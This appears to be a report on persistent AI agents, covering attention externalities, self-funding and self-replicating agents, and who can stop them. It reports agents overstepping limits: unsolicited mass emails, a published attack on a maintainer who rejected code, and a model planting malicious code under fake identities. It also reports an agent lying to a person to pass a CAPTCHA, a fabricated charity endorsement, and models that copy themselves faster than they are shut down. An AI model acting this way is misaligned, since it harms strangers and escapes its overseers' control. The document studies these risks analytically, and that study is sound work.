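An agent could also reduce wasteful computing, for example by finding a forgotten server and switching it off. But using an agent for routine inbox checks is wasteful, because an ordinary mail program can look for new messages at almost no cost and wake the agent only when one needs attention. If the program woke the agent five times a day, reading the agent's instructions would cost 60 cents a day instead of $5.76.

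## What do agents do to shared online spaces and people's attention?

An operator pays for an agent's computing but usually pays nothing for the time of the people the agent contacts. Suppose a message costs one cent to produce and takes two minutes to read. If the reader's time is worth $30 an hour, reading it costs $1, a hundred times what the sender paid. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone who took no part in the decision.

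The sender has no financial reason to consider that cost. If p is the chance that a message succeeds, v is what a success is worth to the sender, and c is the cost of producing the message, sending pays whenever

p × v > c

If a message costs one cent to send and takes $1 of the reader's time, and each success earns the sender $20, sending is profitable even when only one message in 1,900 succeeds. But those 1,900 messages take $1,900 of other people's time. A sender who also had to pay for the reader's time would need about one message in 20 to succeed to break even. Some messages are also useful to the reader, which lowers the true cost.

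A spammer usually sends everyone much the same text and doesn't read the replies, but a persistent agent can record that someone didn't answer, write a different message and try again. People doing the same thing get tired or embarrassed, or find something better to do. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic study of agents in markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent's main cost is computing, not time, so it can start negotiating earlier and keep going longer. Their example is an agent that begins bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027.

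An agent that followed up with 100 people every week for a year would send 5,200 messages at a cost of $52. The recipients would spend about 173 hours reading them, and that time would be worth $5,200.

### Unwanted thank-you letters

AI Village is a public experiment built by the non-profit Sage in which agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue goals that the staff set. On 22 December 2025 the staff asked ten agents to perform as many random acts of kindness as they could that week, and to count an act only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

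The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers and teachers, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). They carefully checked that each email had left the outbox, but mostly counted it as an act of kindness without waiting for the recipient to confirm it. By Christmas Day, one tally had reached 157 acts, but the agents had only one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business.

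Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's logs to reconstruct how one of the emails was sent. Claude Opus 4.5 was trying to thank Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. It found his address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. Three sessions ended before it could send the message, but each time it noted what remained and started another. It finished about six minutes after its first note.

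Pike responded furiously in public. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop", and another programmer, Dan Abramov, told the agents that spamming people wasn't kind. The staff then told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and not to comment or propose code on GitHub. The agents complied. A model wrote AI Digest's summary of these events, and the times in it aren't fully reliable. The summary places the complaints at 18:10 UTC on Christmas Day, but Opus emailed van Rossum at 18:28, according to its own log.

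Adam Binksmith, who helped create AI Village, thought the emails had wasted very little time. He was probably right, since 300 emails at two minutes each would take ten hours, spread over many people. Most of the objections had other grounds. Willison argues that only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time, and that the recipients had nothing to do with the experiment.

Some messages take far longer to deal with because the reader has to check them. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes an earlier two-week period in which AI Village's Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. One charity, Heifer International, declined to use a tool the agents had built, but over dozens of emails the agents turned this refusal into a claim that Heifer had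 validated the tool and was deploying it worldwide. A charity that took the claim seriously would have had to ask Heifer whether it was true.

AI Village began with four agents running for two hours a day. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that it later reached 27 agents running for eight hours a day. That is 27 times as many agent-hours a day, so a bad instruction could do much more harm before anyone corrected it.

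Other experiments have taken up strangers' time. In May 2026 Willison criticised an experiment whose agent sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it made a mistake, and submitted a poor diagram that the police had to send back. Anthropic's false murder tip, described earlier, could have taken up much more of investigators' time if a spam filter hadn't caught it.

### An agent that argued with a rejection

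In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteer maintainers who review changes, closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new contributions. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It posted a link to the post in the discussion of its code (Willison, 2026).

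The agent had chosen a task labelled "good first issue". Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had spent longer describing the problem and measuring the possible gain than he would have needed to fix it himself, because he wanted to give new programmers an easy way to join the project. An agent might save what it learned in its notes, but it's unlikely to become the long-term volunteer that matplotlib's maintainers were hoping for.

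The blog post also took up other people's attention. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually from people who had read its post but not his account. He thinks the post persuaded them because checking every claim takes too much work. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and later withdrew the article.

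The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. The operator had told the agent to create scheduled jobs that checked for mentions, looked for projects and responded to comments. When the agent asked questions, the operator sent replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". The scheduled jobs help explain how a rejection could become an argument, because a program that only submitted code would not have checked for Shambaugh's reply.

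It isn't certain that the agent attacked him on its own. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that it acted without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that an operator directed the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was posing as an AI. The code, the attack and a later apology came within one unbroken 59-hour stretch of activity, which would be hard for a person to keep up. However, no outsider has seen the agent's full logs, and the operator could have invented the account.

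The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. Its account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

### Invented supporters

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking challenges 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The other two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI was testing without the filters that normally prevent misuse for hacking.

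In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge by inserting malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer noticed that the code was malicious and refused. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, it's uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

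Fake supporters do harm even when they fail to get a change accepted. Maintainers can't read everything closely, so they may prioritize a change that several people seem to want. If one agent can pose as all of those people, the number of requests is a very poor measure of real demand. Ignoring such requests would also mean ignoring some real users.

About 8 per cent of AISI's runs included unauthorised actions. This rate can't be applied to ordinary assistants, because AISI chose models that were good at hacking and gave them hacking tasks.

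### People who use AI to write reports

curl is a tool for transferring data that its creator, Daniel Stenberg, estimates has about 30 billion installations. For years the project paid people who found security flaws in it. In January 2026 it received seven submissions in 16 hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*, and many of the reports it was getting were worthless AI-generated text. It ended the payments at the end of the month.

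The number of reports kept rising, but their quality improved. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, dates the improvement to March, when curl returned to HackerOne, a service for handling such reports. By late May, he was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and they were longer, more detailed and better than ever. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that he was working more than ever and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours.

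Better reports can take more of a maintainer's time than bad ones, because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. In *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) counted seven reports in one week in April, and one of them described a real security flaw. Several recent reports had pointed to ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. If each report took three hours to investigate, finding that one flaw would have taken 21 hours. This could still be a good use of time for curl, which has billions of installations, but the work that benefits its users falls on a handful of maintainers.

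These reports are mostly evidence about people using AI tools, not about persistent agents. In a talk reported by LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg said the problem was humans, who would keep submitting reports as long as AI made it easy and marketers told them it worked. Some reports may come from agents running alone, but no one has counted them.

| Case | Who chose whom to contact? | Could it continue without a person? | What stopped it? |
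|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village emails | Agents | Yes, during each day's session | New instructions from the staff |
| Attack on Shambaugh | Probably the agent | Yes, through scheduled jobs | The account went quiet after Shambaugh's request |
| AISI challenge | An agent | Yes, until the run ended | The maintainer refused the code |
| Reports to curl | Mostly people | No clear evidence | curl stopped accepting reports for five weeks |

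One instruction stopped ten agents in AI Village because they had the same operator. curl's reporters have no common operator, and anyone Stenberg banned could open a new account the next day. People do lose interest when something stops paying, but a persistent agent may continue unless its operator has told it when to stop.

### Traffic that nobody reads

Agents can also cost website owners money without writing to anyone, because the owner pays to serve each page an agent loads. Visitors don't pay for individual requests, partly because one request costs so little. Shahidi and colleagues expect traffic to grow enormously as agents browse on people's behalf, but they give no measurements.

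Wikipedia offers an early indication of what automated traffic costs shared sites. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download images and videos had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because of automated programs. Bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. Per page view, bots therefore caused about three and a half times as much of this traffic as people did. Their traffic is more expensive because they also load obscure pages, which have to come from a central data centre, while people tend to read popular pages, which are stored on nearby servers.

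Most of that growth came from programs collecting material to train AI models, so it doesn't measure the burden agents place on sites. Persistent agents could add a different kind of load by checking the same page repeatedly. An agent that checks a page every half hour makes 17,520 visits a year, compared with 52 for a person who looks once a week. If 100,000 agents did this, the site would receive 4.8 million requests a day, or about 56 a second. Serving the same stored page each time would use fairly few resources, and notifying agents when the page changed would use even fewer.

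Agents can also reduce the income of sites that depend on advertising. Advertisers pay for views and clicks, but an agent can load or click on an advertisement that no person sees, so the advertiser pays for attention it didn't get. If advertisers respond by paying less per view, the site earns less from its human readers too.

### What was Moltbook?

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit, designed for AI agents to post on while people watch. It spread in early 2026 along with OpenClaw, which let many agents use it. In *Import AI 443*, an essay written on 1 February, Clark describes posts about whether agents should treat Claude as a god and how it feels to switch underlying models. Other posts discussed security holes in OpenClaw, promoted cryptocurrency scams or analysed what the site's top ten posts had in common.

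Clark compares Moltbook to the Wright brothers' first flights, as a crude demonstration of something that could become important. He describes it as having tens of thousands of agents, while most earlier experiments had tens or perhaps hundreds. He calls it the first "agent ecology" to combine that scale with the disorder of the real world.

He is most interested in what such a site could lead to. Agents might trade with one another or pay people to do tasks. A developer might train new models on the most useful discussions, then send those models back to the site. Agents might also use it as a shared notepad, to influence newly arrived agents or to coordinate on a large scale. He expects people to enter more and more online spaces where agents are already having conversations that people can't follow. People would need "translation agents" to explain what was happening, and some way to be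 confident that these agents remained loyal to them.

Moltbook's size and its agents' independence from people are both doubtful. The site claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but the security company Wiz found in an exposed database that they had only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Registered accounts needn't be active, either. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that 54 per cent of Moltbook's activity came from people posing as bots, though he notes that this could mean people prompting their agents or posting more directly. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the site contained a huge amount of human activity presented as impressive AI behaviour.

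This weakens Moltbook as evidence of what agents do when left alone. An agent, its owner or a person with no agent could have thought up a post about an AI god. Clark's point about shared notepads has held up better, although the best evidence for it comes from outside Moltbook. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July coordinated through a message board they had set up themselves.

Moltbook may also have influenced the agent that attacked Shambaugh. The agent's operator said it had spent time there early on, and didn't know when the line "Don't stand down" was added to the file that defined its personality. The agent could edit that file, so it might have picked up the idea from other agents' posts, but the operator might also have written the line and forgotten.

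Moltbook probably takes up less of people's attention than the emails did, because its readers choose to visit. On a site that people depend on, though, 88 accounts would add the same number of posts whether they acted independently or followed one person's orders, so the distinction would matter little to other users.

### How sensible choices lead to congestion

Shahidi and colleagues explain why overuse can happen even when each person uses an agent sensibly. Agents reduce transaction costs, the effort of finding someone to deal with, agreeing terms and checking that both sides keep to them. That makes it worthwhile to contact people nobody would have bothered to contact before, but those people have no more time than they did before.

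When people use agents to send more job applications, each application can get less attention. Suppose 100 people want similar jobs at 100 companies. Each person sends one application, and each company can read one carefully. If everyone uses an agent to send five applications, each company receives five on average but can still read only one carefully, so each application has a one in five chance of being read that way. Applicants are no better off than before, but anyone who goes back to sending one application does worse than the rest.

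Employers also learn less from the applications. A carefully tailored letter used to suggest that the applicant really wanted the job, because writing it took an evening, but it is much less informative if an agent can write it in seconds. Shahidi and colleagues cite companies that report receiving several times as many applications as in earlier years. Much of that increase involves people using AI to write, so it shows how congestion arises but doesn't measure the effect of persistent agents.

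Agents could also reduce congestion by helping people contact fewer, better-chosen employers. In deferred acceptance, a matching method economists have long known, each applicant applies to their first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps the best applicant and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and so on until none of them has an employer left to try. In the end, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they have. Few labour markets use this method, probably because people would have to rank too many options.

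An agent could produce that ranking from a written description of what its user wants. Shahidi and colleagues report research in which a model ranked a large set of tasks more accurately than people ranked smaller sets. The whole process could then run on a computer, and employers would not have to read thousands of letters. But employers and applicants would have to join the same system, and anyone with an agent could still send applications outside it.

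### Making senders pay

A fee of $1 a message would make the sender in the first example pay for the reader's attention. Economists call this a Pigouvian charge, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing harmful side effects. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that social media sites may have to charge for posts. The internet company Cloudflare already offers "pay-per-crawl", which lets website owners charge automated visitors.

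Fees discourage messages that are worth little to the sender, but they also exclude people with little money. A student reporting a first bug would pay as much as a marketing company. A refundable deposit seems fairer, but honest people could still lose it. In the April week when curl received seven reports, one described a real security flaw. If each report had required a $50 deposit, returned only for confirmed flaws, reporters would have lost about $43 per report on average. Returning the deposit for every honest attempt would be kinder to newcomers, but maintainers would have to judge who was honest.

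Useful agents would have to pay fees too. If each shop charged one cent, an agent comparing prices at 300 shops would spend $3 on a search, so it might check only the largest ones. A fee would do less to restrain a well-funded operator or an agent that could earn its own money.

curl tried the opposite approach by removing the reward for sending reports. That took away one reason to submit poor ones, but the total number continued to rise. AI tools were improving at the same time, so this doesn't show that the payments had no effect.

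### Limiting who can take part

Rate limits cap how many messages or page requests an account can make in a given time. They suit harmless agents well, because an agent watching for price changes can usually wait an hour. But a limit on each account achieves little if it's easy to open another account. Sites can set tighter limits for new accounts, which slows newcomers but not established users.

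Proof of personhood is meant to prevent one person from creating many identities. The World Foundation, for example, scans people's irises so that each person can prove they are unique without revealing who they are. A similar requirement on GitHub would have made it much harder for AISI's agent to invent several supporters. It might not have stopped MJ Rathbun, whose operator could have passed the check once and then given the agent the account. Shahidi and colleagues make the same objection to sites that only require people to log in.

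These systems also need very wide adoption to work. Until then, they would shut out newcomers who can't or don't want to get a scan. They would also shut out useful agents unless a person could vouch for them, which depends on the systems for identifying agents and their operators covered in a later section.

A project can instead restrict contributions. matplotlib does this mildly by requiring a person to take part in new code contributions. curl went further. Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026) reports that the project would accept no security reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August. The break protected the maintainers' time, but anyone who found a serious flaw on the first day would have had to wait 33 days to report it, and attackers who found the same flaw could have exploited it in the meantime.

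Banning only AI-assisted work would also keep out useful reports. According to Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections in curl. A ban is hard to enforce, too. When curl asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, a few did at first, but then people stopped admitting it. Honest newcomers are the people most likely to follow such a rule.

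### Agents that read for people

People could also use agents to filter what other agents send. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to pass on only what their users want and to be less susceptible to advertising. Clark's translation agents would do a similar job in spaces where agents talk to one another.

Filtering messages could save people a lot of time. Suppose someone receives 1,000 messages, of which 20 are welcome, and a filter lets through 95 per cent of the welcome messages and 5 per cent of the others. At two minutes a message, the person spends a little over two hours reading 68 messages instead of 33 hours reading all 1,000. If the filter costs one cent a message, it saves more than $900 of the reader's time for $10.

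The filter also blocks one welcome message, which is more likely to come from a newcomer if the filter favours people the user already knows. A useful agent with no track record faces the same problem. Websites and advertisers will also try to sway the filters, as some already do by writing pages to influence language models.

Persistent senders are especially hard to filter. A message with a 5 per cent chance of getting through will probably fail, but an agent that sends 20 versions of it has about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through, if each attempt is independent. The filter can prevent this by recording earlier attempts and blocking further ones, but only if it can link them to the same sender.

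## Could agents pay for themselves and compete with people?

A fee or a monthly bill restrains an agent only if it comes out of someone's pocket. An agent that earned its own money could go on paying after its operator had lost interest. Some writers think such agents would multiply and come to compete with people. Their argument has three steps:

- An agent that earns at least as much as it costs can keep running without anyone's support.
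- If it can also start copies that pay their own way, the number of agents grows.
- If the copies differ, and pass their differences on, the kinds that earn more or are harder to shut down become more common.

The last step doesn't require any agent to want to survive, just as bacteria don't have to want to resist a drug.

Two forum essays set out this argument with different degrees of confidence. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* follows an imaginary coding agent that starts with $50. It earns $40 for building a web page, spends $30 of that on the model and keeps $10. Once it has more than $150, it starts a copy of itself and gives it $50 and notes on what it has learned. Some descendants thrive by bidding low, others run out of money on jobs that are too hard, and one takes advance payments and disappears. The author says that self-sustaining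 agents will come, but gives no date or probability and calls the scenarios illustrative. The author also accepts that agents can't yet survive alone, because they get stuck and need people's help.

*The Agentic Clusterfuck* describes a scenario that begins with an open-source agent that makes a modest profit on average. If running such agents returned more than other investments, people would have a reason to start huge numbers of them, and agents with no legal or ethical limits might earn more through scams and ransomware. The author gives about a 35 per cent chance that something vaguely like this will happen in the next few years. The author presumably thinks it more likely that some agent will cover its own costs, since that is only one part of the scenario.

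### When many agents chase the same money

Suppose agents can earn a total of $1 million a day from some activity, however many of them take part, and each costs $20 a day to run. If N agents share the money equally, each makes a daily profit of

1,000,000 / N − 20

| Agents | Each earns | Profit per agent | Total running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 | $80 | $200,000 |
| 25,000 | $40 | $20 | $500,000 |
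| 50,000 | $20 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| 60,000 | $16.67 | −$3.33 | $1,200,000 |

New agents keep joining as long as they can make a profit, so entry stops at 50,000 agents, when running costs use up the whole $1 million.

This explains the fear of waste. If 10,000 agents could do all the useful work, the other 40,000 would use $800,000 of computing a day and add nothing. Each would still have a reason to join. The 10,001st agent, for example, would earn almost $100 a day and spend $20, but nearly all of its earnings would come out of the other agents' share. Fishers have the same incentive to crowd into waters that are open to everyone.

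The waste is greatest when agents compete for a fixed prize, such as the profit from a price difference between two markets. If customers pay for useful work, competition should lower the price instead. The agents' profits would still disappear, but customers would keep much of the money.

The same calculation supports a commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* who hopes that profit margins will quickly narrow if everyone runs such agents. At 50,000 agents, no agent has a surplus to spend on copies, so growth stops. But the 50,000 agents remain, and if running costs halve, there is room for 100,000. A better-than-average agent can also still make a profit. If it costs $15 a day to run while the others cost $20, it has $5 a day to spend on copying itself.

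### Why a company could undercut an independent agent

Another commenter argues that independent agents would lose to companies running the same model. A large company pays less for computing, storage and electricity, and already has customers. If its agents cost $15 a day, it can keep adding them until each earns only $15. An independent agent that costs $20 would then lose $5 a day and use up a $200 reserve in 40 days. The commenter expects the same to happen in crime, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would have similar advantages.

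This is a good reason to doubt that independent agents would take over a large market. It doesn't mean there would be fewer agents, since the same pool supports about 66,700 at $15 each.

An independent agent does have one advantage, which is that it has no owner who expects a profit. If the company wants to make $6 a day from each agent, each must bring in $21 a day, while an independent agent could stay in business on $20. It might also survive in a market too small to interest a company.

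### What an agent needs to break even

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition for self-funding as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The costs cover running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, making payments, and failed attempts.

Failures can easily remove a small profit. In the essay's example, the agent spends $30 on a job worth $40. If the client pays only for a successful job and p is the chance of success, the agent breaks even when

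40p = 30

so it has to succeed 75 per cent of the time. At the 46 per cent success rate of OpenAI's research agents on tasks of two to four hours, the imaginary agent would earn an average of $18.40 per attempt and lose $11.60. A model that cut the cost to $3 would need to succeed only 7.5 per cent of the time, but competitors could use it too and lower their prices.

*On economics of a s i agents* argues that cheaper computing can't solve this problem for long jobs. An agent's costs grow faster than the length of the task, while a person's grow in proportion to it. On complex tasks, the largest cost is having people check the agent's work. Compaction slows the growth in computing costs, as shown earlier, but doesn't reduce the need for checking. An agent working alone could leave the checking to its client, who would then probably pay less.

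Qu and colleagues reply that an agent could support itself by doing one narrow kind of work well, or by running only when there was money to make. They consider self-funding agents a near-term possibility, but agree there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions. They cite a 2025 test on freelance projects, in which even leading agents succeeded only 2.5 per cent of the time. That result predates most of the models discussed here, so it's a poor guide to what agents can earn now.

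### Truth Terminal's money

The best-known AI "millionaire" is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on X. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen asked it about its goals and financial needs, then sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* describes this as a one-time grant. Truth Terminal's creator, Andy Ayrey, approved its posts and decided whom it interacted with.

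Most of Truth Terminal's later wealth came from a cryptocurrency token called GOAT. According to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, traders created and promoted the token in response to the bot's posts. The bot received some of the tokens, which came to be worth over a million dollars. In other accounts, Truth Terminal issued the token itself, but CIP's version is probably more reliable because CIP interviewed Ayrey.

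The Daily Dot reported on a viral post claiming that the bot was essentially worth $150 million, but that figure was the market value of the token, not the bot's own money. Even the million dollars was a value on paper, because selling a large holding quickly can push the price down.

Truth Terminal therefore showed that an AI character could attract a great deal of money, but not that an agent could earn a living. The money came from a gift and from speculation, and a person chose what Truth Terminal posted.

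### Agents that had to pay to keep running

Later projects made an agent's survival depend on its income. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studies one of these, Spore.fun, which launched in December 2024. Each agent created a "meme coin", a token whose price depends mostly on attention, promoted it on X and used the proceeds to rent computing power. If the coin's market value reached $500,000, the software created a new agent with slightly altered settings. An agent that didn't reach this target in time, for example within 14 days, was supposed to shut down.

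Spore.fun produced 13 descendants of its original agent over four generations. By May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. It came much closer than Truth Terminal to covering its own costs, but its money still came from people betting on a token.

It also needed human help. Automated traders bought up new tokens as soon as they appeared and wiped out an early generation, so the developers rewrote the launch process. The developers could also shut down any agent, and X could suspend its account.

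By early 2026 anyone could download a template for an agent that had to pay for its own computing. Bankless' *Web 4 cost of autonomy* describes one called the Automaton, which regularly checks its wallet as well as its tasks. It cuts its spending when money runs low and stops running when it has none left. The project's creator, Sigil, put it this way: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." This gives the agent a reason to earn money but doesn't guarantee that anyone will buy its work.

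Build or Die (2026), a platform that hosts agents with limited budgets, keeps a public list of those that ran out of money. One woke about 900 times to check whether other programs had requested its service, but none had. Another received five requests and was paid for none of them. The list leaves out agents that are still running, so it can't be used to calculate a survival rate.

*79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, a blog by samiopenlife presented as an agent's own accounts, gives a longer record. It reports that the agent spent $2,370 and earned $50, about 2 per cent of its costs. All five of its ways to earn money failed within the first 40 days. The blog is anonymous, and nobody has audited its figures.

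Qu and colleagues cite a more successful case, in which a developer said that his agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention a model that costs about $1 an hour to run. Running it nonstop for a week would cost about $168, which would leave about $32 of the $200 for other expenses. But we don't know what the blogging agent cost to run, or whether its income lasted beyond that week.

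| Case | Gift or budget | Token speculation | Payment for work | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | $50,000 | Tokens worth over $1 million | None reported | Creator approved posts |
| Spore.fun's original agent | None reported | About $114,000 in its wallet | None reported | Developers rewrote the launch process |
| samiopenlife | About $30 a day | None reported | $50 in 79 days | Not clear |
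| Blogging agent | Not clear | None reported | About $200 in a week | Developer built the agent |

None of these cases includes an audited profit. Anthropic's office shop came closer to an ordinary business, but it relied on help from people. Agents can receive money, spend it and sometimes get paid for work, but the evidence doesn't show that any agent has covered all its costs from that work for a long period without help.

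### Can an agent copy itself?

The imaginary coding agent copies itself by starting another program that uses the same paid model. This is technically easy, but the model's provider could stop every copy by closing the agent's account.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a stricter definition of self-replication, which requires the agent to install a complete working copy of itself on another machine without human supervision, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). A provider can't switch off such a copy by closing an account. Clark warned in his Moltbook essay that companies will lose this means of control once open-weight models, which anyone can download, are good enough to run such agents. The agents could then spread as far as the available computing power allowed.

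Researchers have tested parts of this process since 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), METR found in early tests that agents based on GPT-4 and Claude could navigate websites to obtain computing and set up a basic server for a model. They could also get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, by telling a person they had poor eyesight and needed help.

Models have improved since then. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the five best models were good at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and keep access to them. An agent needs all of these skills. If it had an independent 60 per cent chance of success at each of four stages, it would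 complete all four about 13 per cent of the time, though it might be able to try again.

These were simplified tests in controlled settings. AISI warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try to.

The newer *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) covers the whole sequence, reporting that open-weight models could break into simple test machines and install copies of themselves there. The most advanced models succeeded much more often. This was a controlled demonstration, and real networks usually have better defences and people who respond to attacks.

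An agent that hacks into other people's computers and runs on them has few bills, because the owners pay for the computing. Cheaper corporate agents therefore couldn't drive it out of business. One commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* predicts that a self-replicating program of this kind, based on a language model, will appear outside the laboratory by July 2027.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) is the closest attempt to combine paying for computing with copying. It describes file-sharing servers that pay for their own hosting and buy more servers to copy themselves onto. The researchers tested the software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server rental market before any full live deployment. Such tests can show that the software works, but not whether real customers would pay or real hosting companies would close its accounts.

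### Copying faster than people can shut copies down

A group of agents can survive the loss of any one copy if the others replace it quickly enough. Qu and colleagues write this condition as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which each copy produces new working copies and λ_takedown is the rate at which copies are lost. Suppose each copy makes another every 30 days on average. If copies last an average of 20 days, each leaves only two-thirds of a successor and the group dies out. If they last 60 days, each leaves two successors and the group usually grows.

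Chance matters most at the start. If losses and new copies occur randomly at constant rates, a group that starts with one agent still has a 50 per cent chance of dying out when copies last 60 days. For a group that starts with ten agents, the chance is about 0.1 per cent. Such a group is therefore much easier to stop early, but companies sometimes take weeks or months to notice what their own agents have done.

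Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies and governments can make such agents rarer but can't rule them out, because copies can move between companies and countries. This argument is reasonable for agents that run on open-weight models, but an agent that depends on one company's model is much easier to stop, wherever its other software runs.

There is also little evidence that models try to replicate for their own sake. AISI had found no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that models have attempted it in controlled tests, but says current systems may have no lasting motivation to do so. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took over its servers for the sake of a test. However, a person could supply the motivation by telling an agent to copy itself whenever it could afford to.

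### Would selection favour the agents that last?

If agents multiply, a trait that gives even a small advantage can become common. Suppose one agent in 100 has a change that lets agents of its kind increase in number by 10 per cent a week, while the others increase by 5 per cent. Agents with the change would make up about 10 per cent of the total after one year and 56 per cent after two. This assumes that the change passes reliably from copy to copy and remains useful throughout.

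*The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that the most successful copies of an agent will be those that make money more efficiently, evade detection or resist interference. A copy that ignored a limit might earn more than one that obeyed it, and so leave more copies. One commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* compares the effect on safety training to a cancer that eventually escapes the body's defences. Qu and colleagues think a single agent could also drift towards illegal work if it kept adjusting its methods to raise its income. They expect good safety training to make this less likely, but not to prevent it entirely.

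Agents could adapt faster than living things because they don't have to rely on random changes. The imaginary coding agent tells its copy to keep a list of attempted fixes, which halves the cost of the copy's first job. But an agent could also pass on mistakes this way.

Spore.fun is the closest thing to a real test of selection, but it doesn't support the argument very well. The agents made copies with inherited differences, and some earned far more than others. Two agents with identical code, Adam and Eve, came to disagree about whether people should have a say in designing the agents' offspring, apparently because they had had different conversations. But traders' enthusiasm often mattered more to an agent's success than its design did. The protection against automated traders came from the developers rather than from selection. Every descendant was gone within five months, and there was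 no sign that later generations had become better at surviving.

People will also do much of the selecting. Developers will tend to copy useful or profitable agents and shut down the rest. That could favour safer agents, but a developer who profits from scams would copy the agents that are best at scamming. Most developers who let an agent copy itself would presumably want some of the money it earns. Qu and colleagues expect early designs to share a wallet with the developer or send back part of the profit. If all the copies depend on a shared wallet, the developer can stop them by emptying it.

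### From money to computing and electricity

Agents would first compete with people for paid work. Qu and colleagues expect freelance programmers in junior and mid-level jobs to face the most pressure, because many of those jobs divide easily into small tasks that a program can check. Agents could also become employers, since some websites already let them hire people for physical tasks. Company-owned agents would put the same pressure on wages, so this concern applies even if agents never become independent.

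An agent that makes money can spend it on more computing, which requires electricity. Based on the token prices and Couch's energy estimates from the earlier section, each dollar spent on the model uses about 98 watt-hours of electricity. The 50,000 agents in the example would together draw about 4 megawatts. To use 1 per cent of the electricity expected to go to data centres in 2026, agents would have to spend around $160 million a day, or $58 billion a year.

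Agents could cause local or temporary shortages well before that. In *Agentic mess*, a fictional scenario, agents bid up the price of scarce goods and block one another's access to computing. People could be priced out in the same way. Suppose a student would pay up to $5 to process a million tokens, while an agent can earn $6 from them. At $4, both would buy. If computing becomes scarce and the price rises to $5.50, only the agent would buy, even if the student's work is more valuable to society.

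Higher prices would encourage companies to build more data centres, but these take time to build and also need electricity. Shortages would limit the agents too. A commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* expects their numbers to level off once they start depriving one another of resources. An agent with no owner might keep up its demand for computing longer than a company would, because it could spend its entire surplus on it instead of paying some to shareholders.

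## Who is responsible for a persistent agent, and who can stop it?

A prepaid account can keep an agent running after its operator loses interest, even if the agent earns no money. Suppose a collector sets up an agent to look for old cameras, email their owners and offer to buy them. It runs on a rented computer and calls a company's model every half hour. The collector pays three years' rent in advance, puts $1,000 of credit in the model account, and then forgets about the agent. At 92 cents a day, the earlier estimate for an idle agent with caching, the credit would last almost three years.

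Several companies know something about this agent, but none knows that its operator has lost interest. The hosting company knows that a rented machine is switched on, and the model's developer knows that an account is sending requests. To both, this looks like use by a satisfied customer. The camera owners know that somebody keeps writing to them, but only the agent receives complaints sent to the sender's address.

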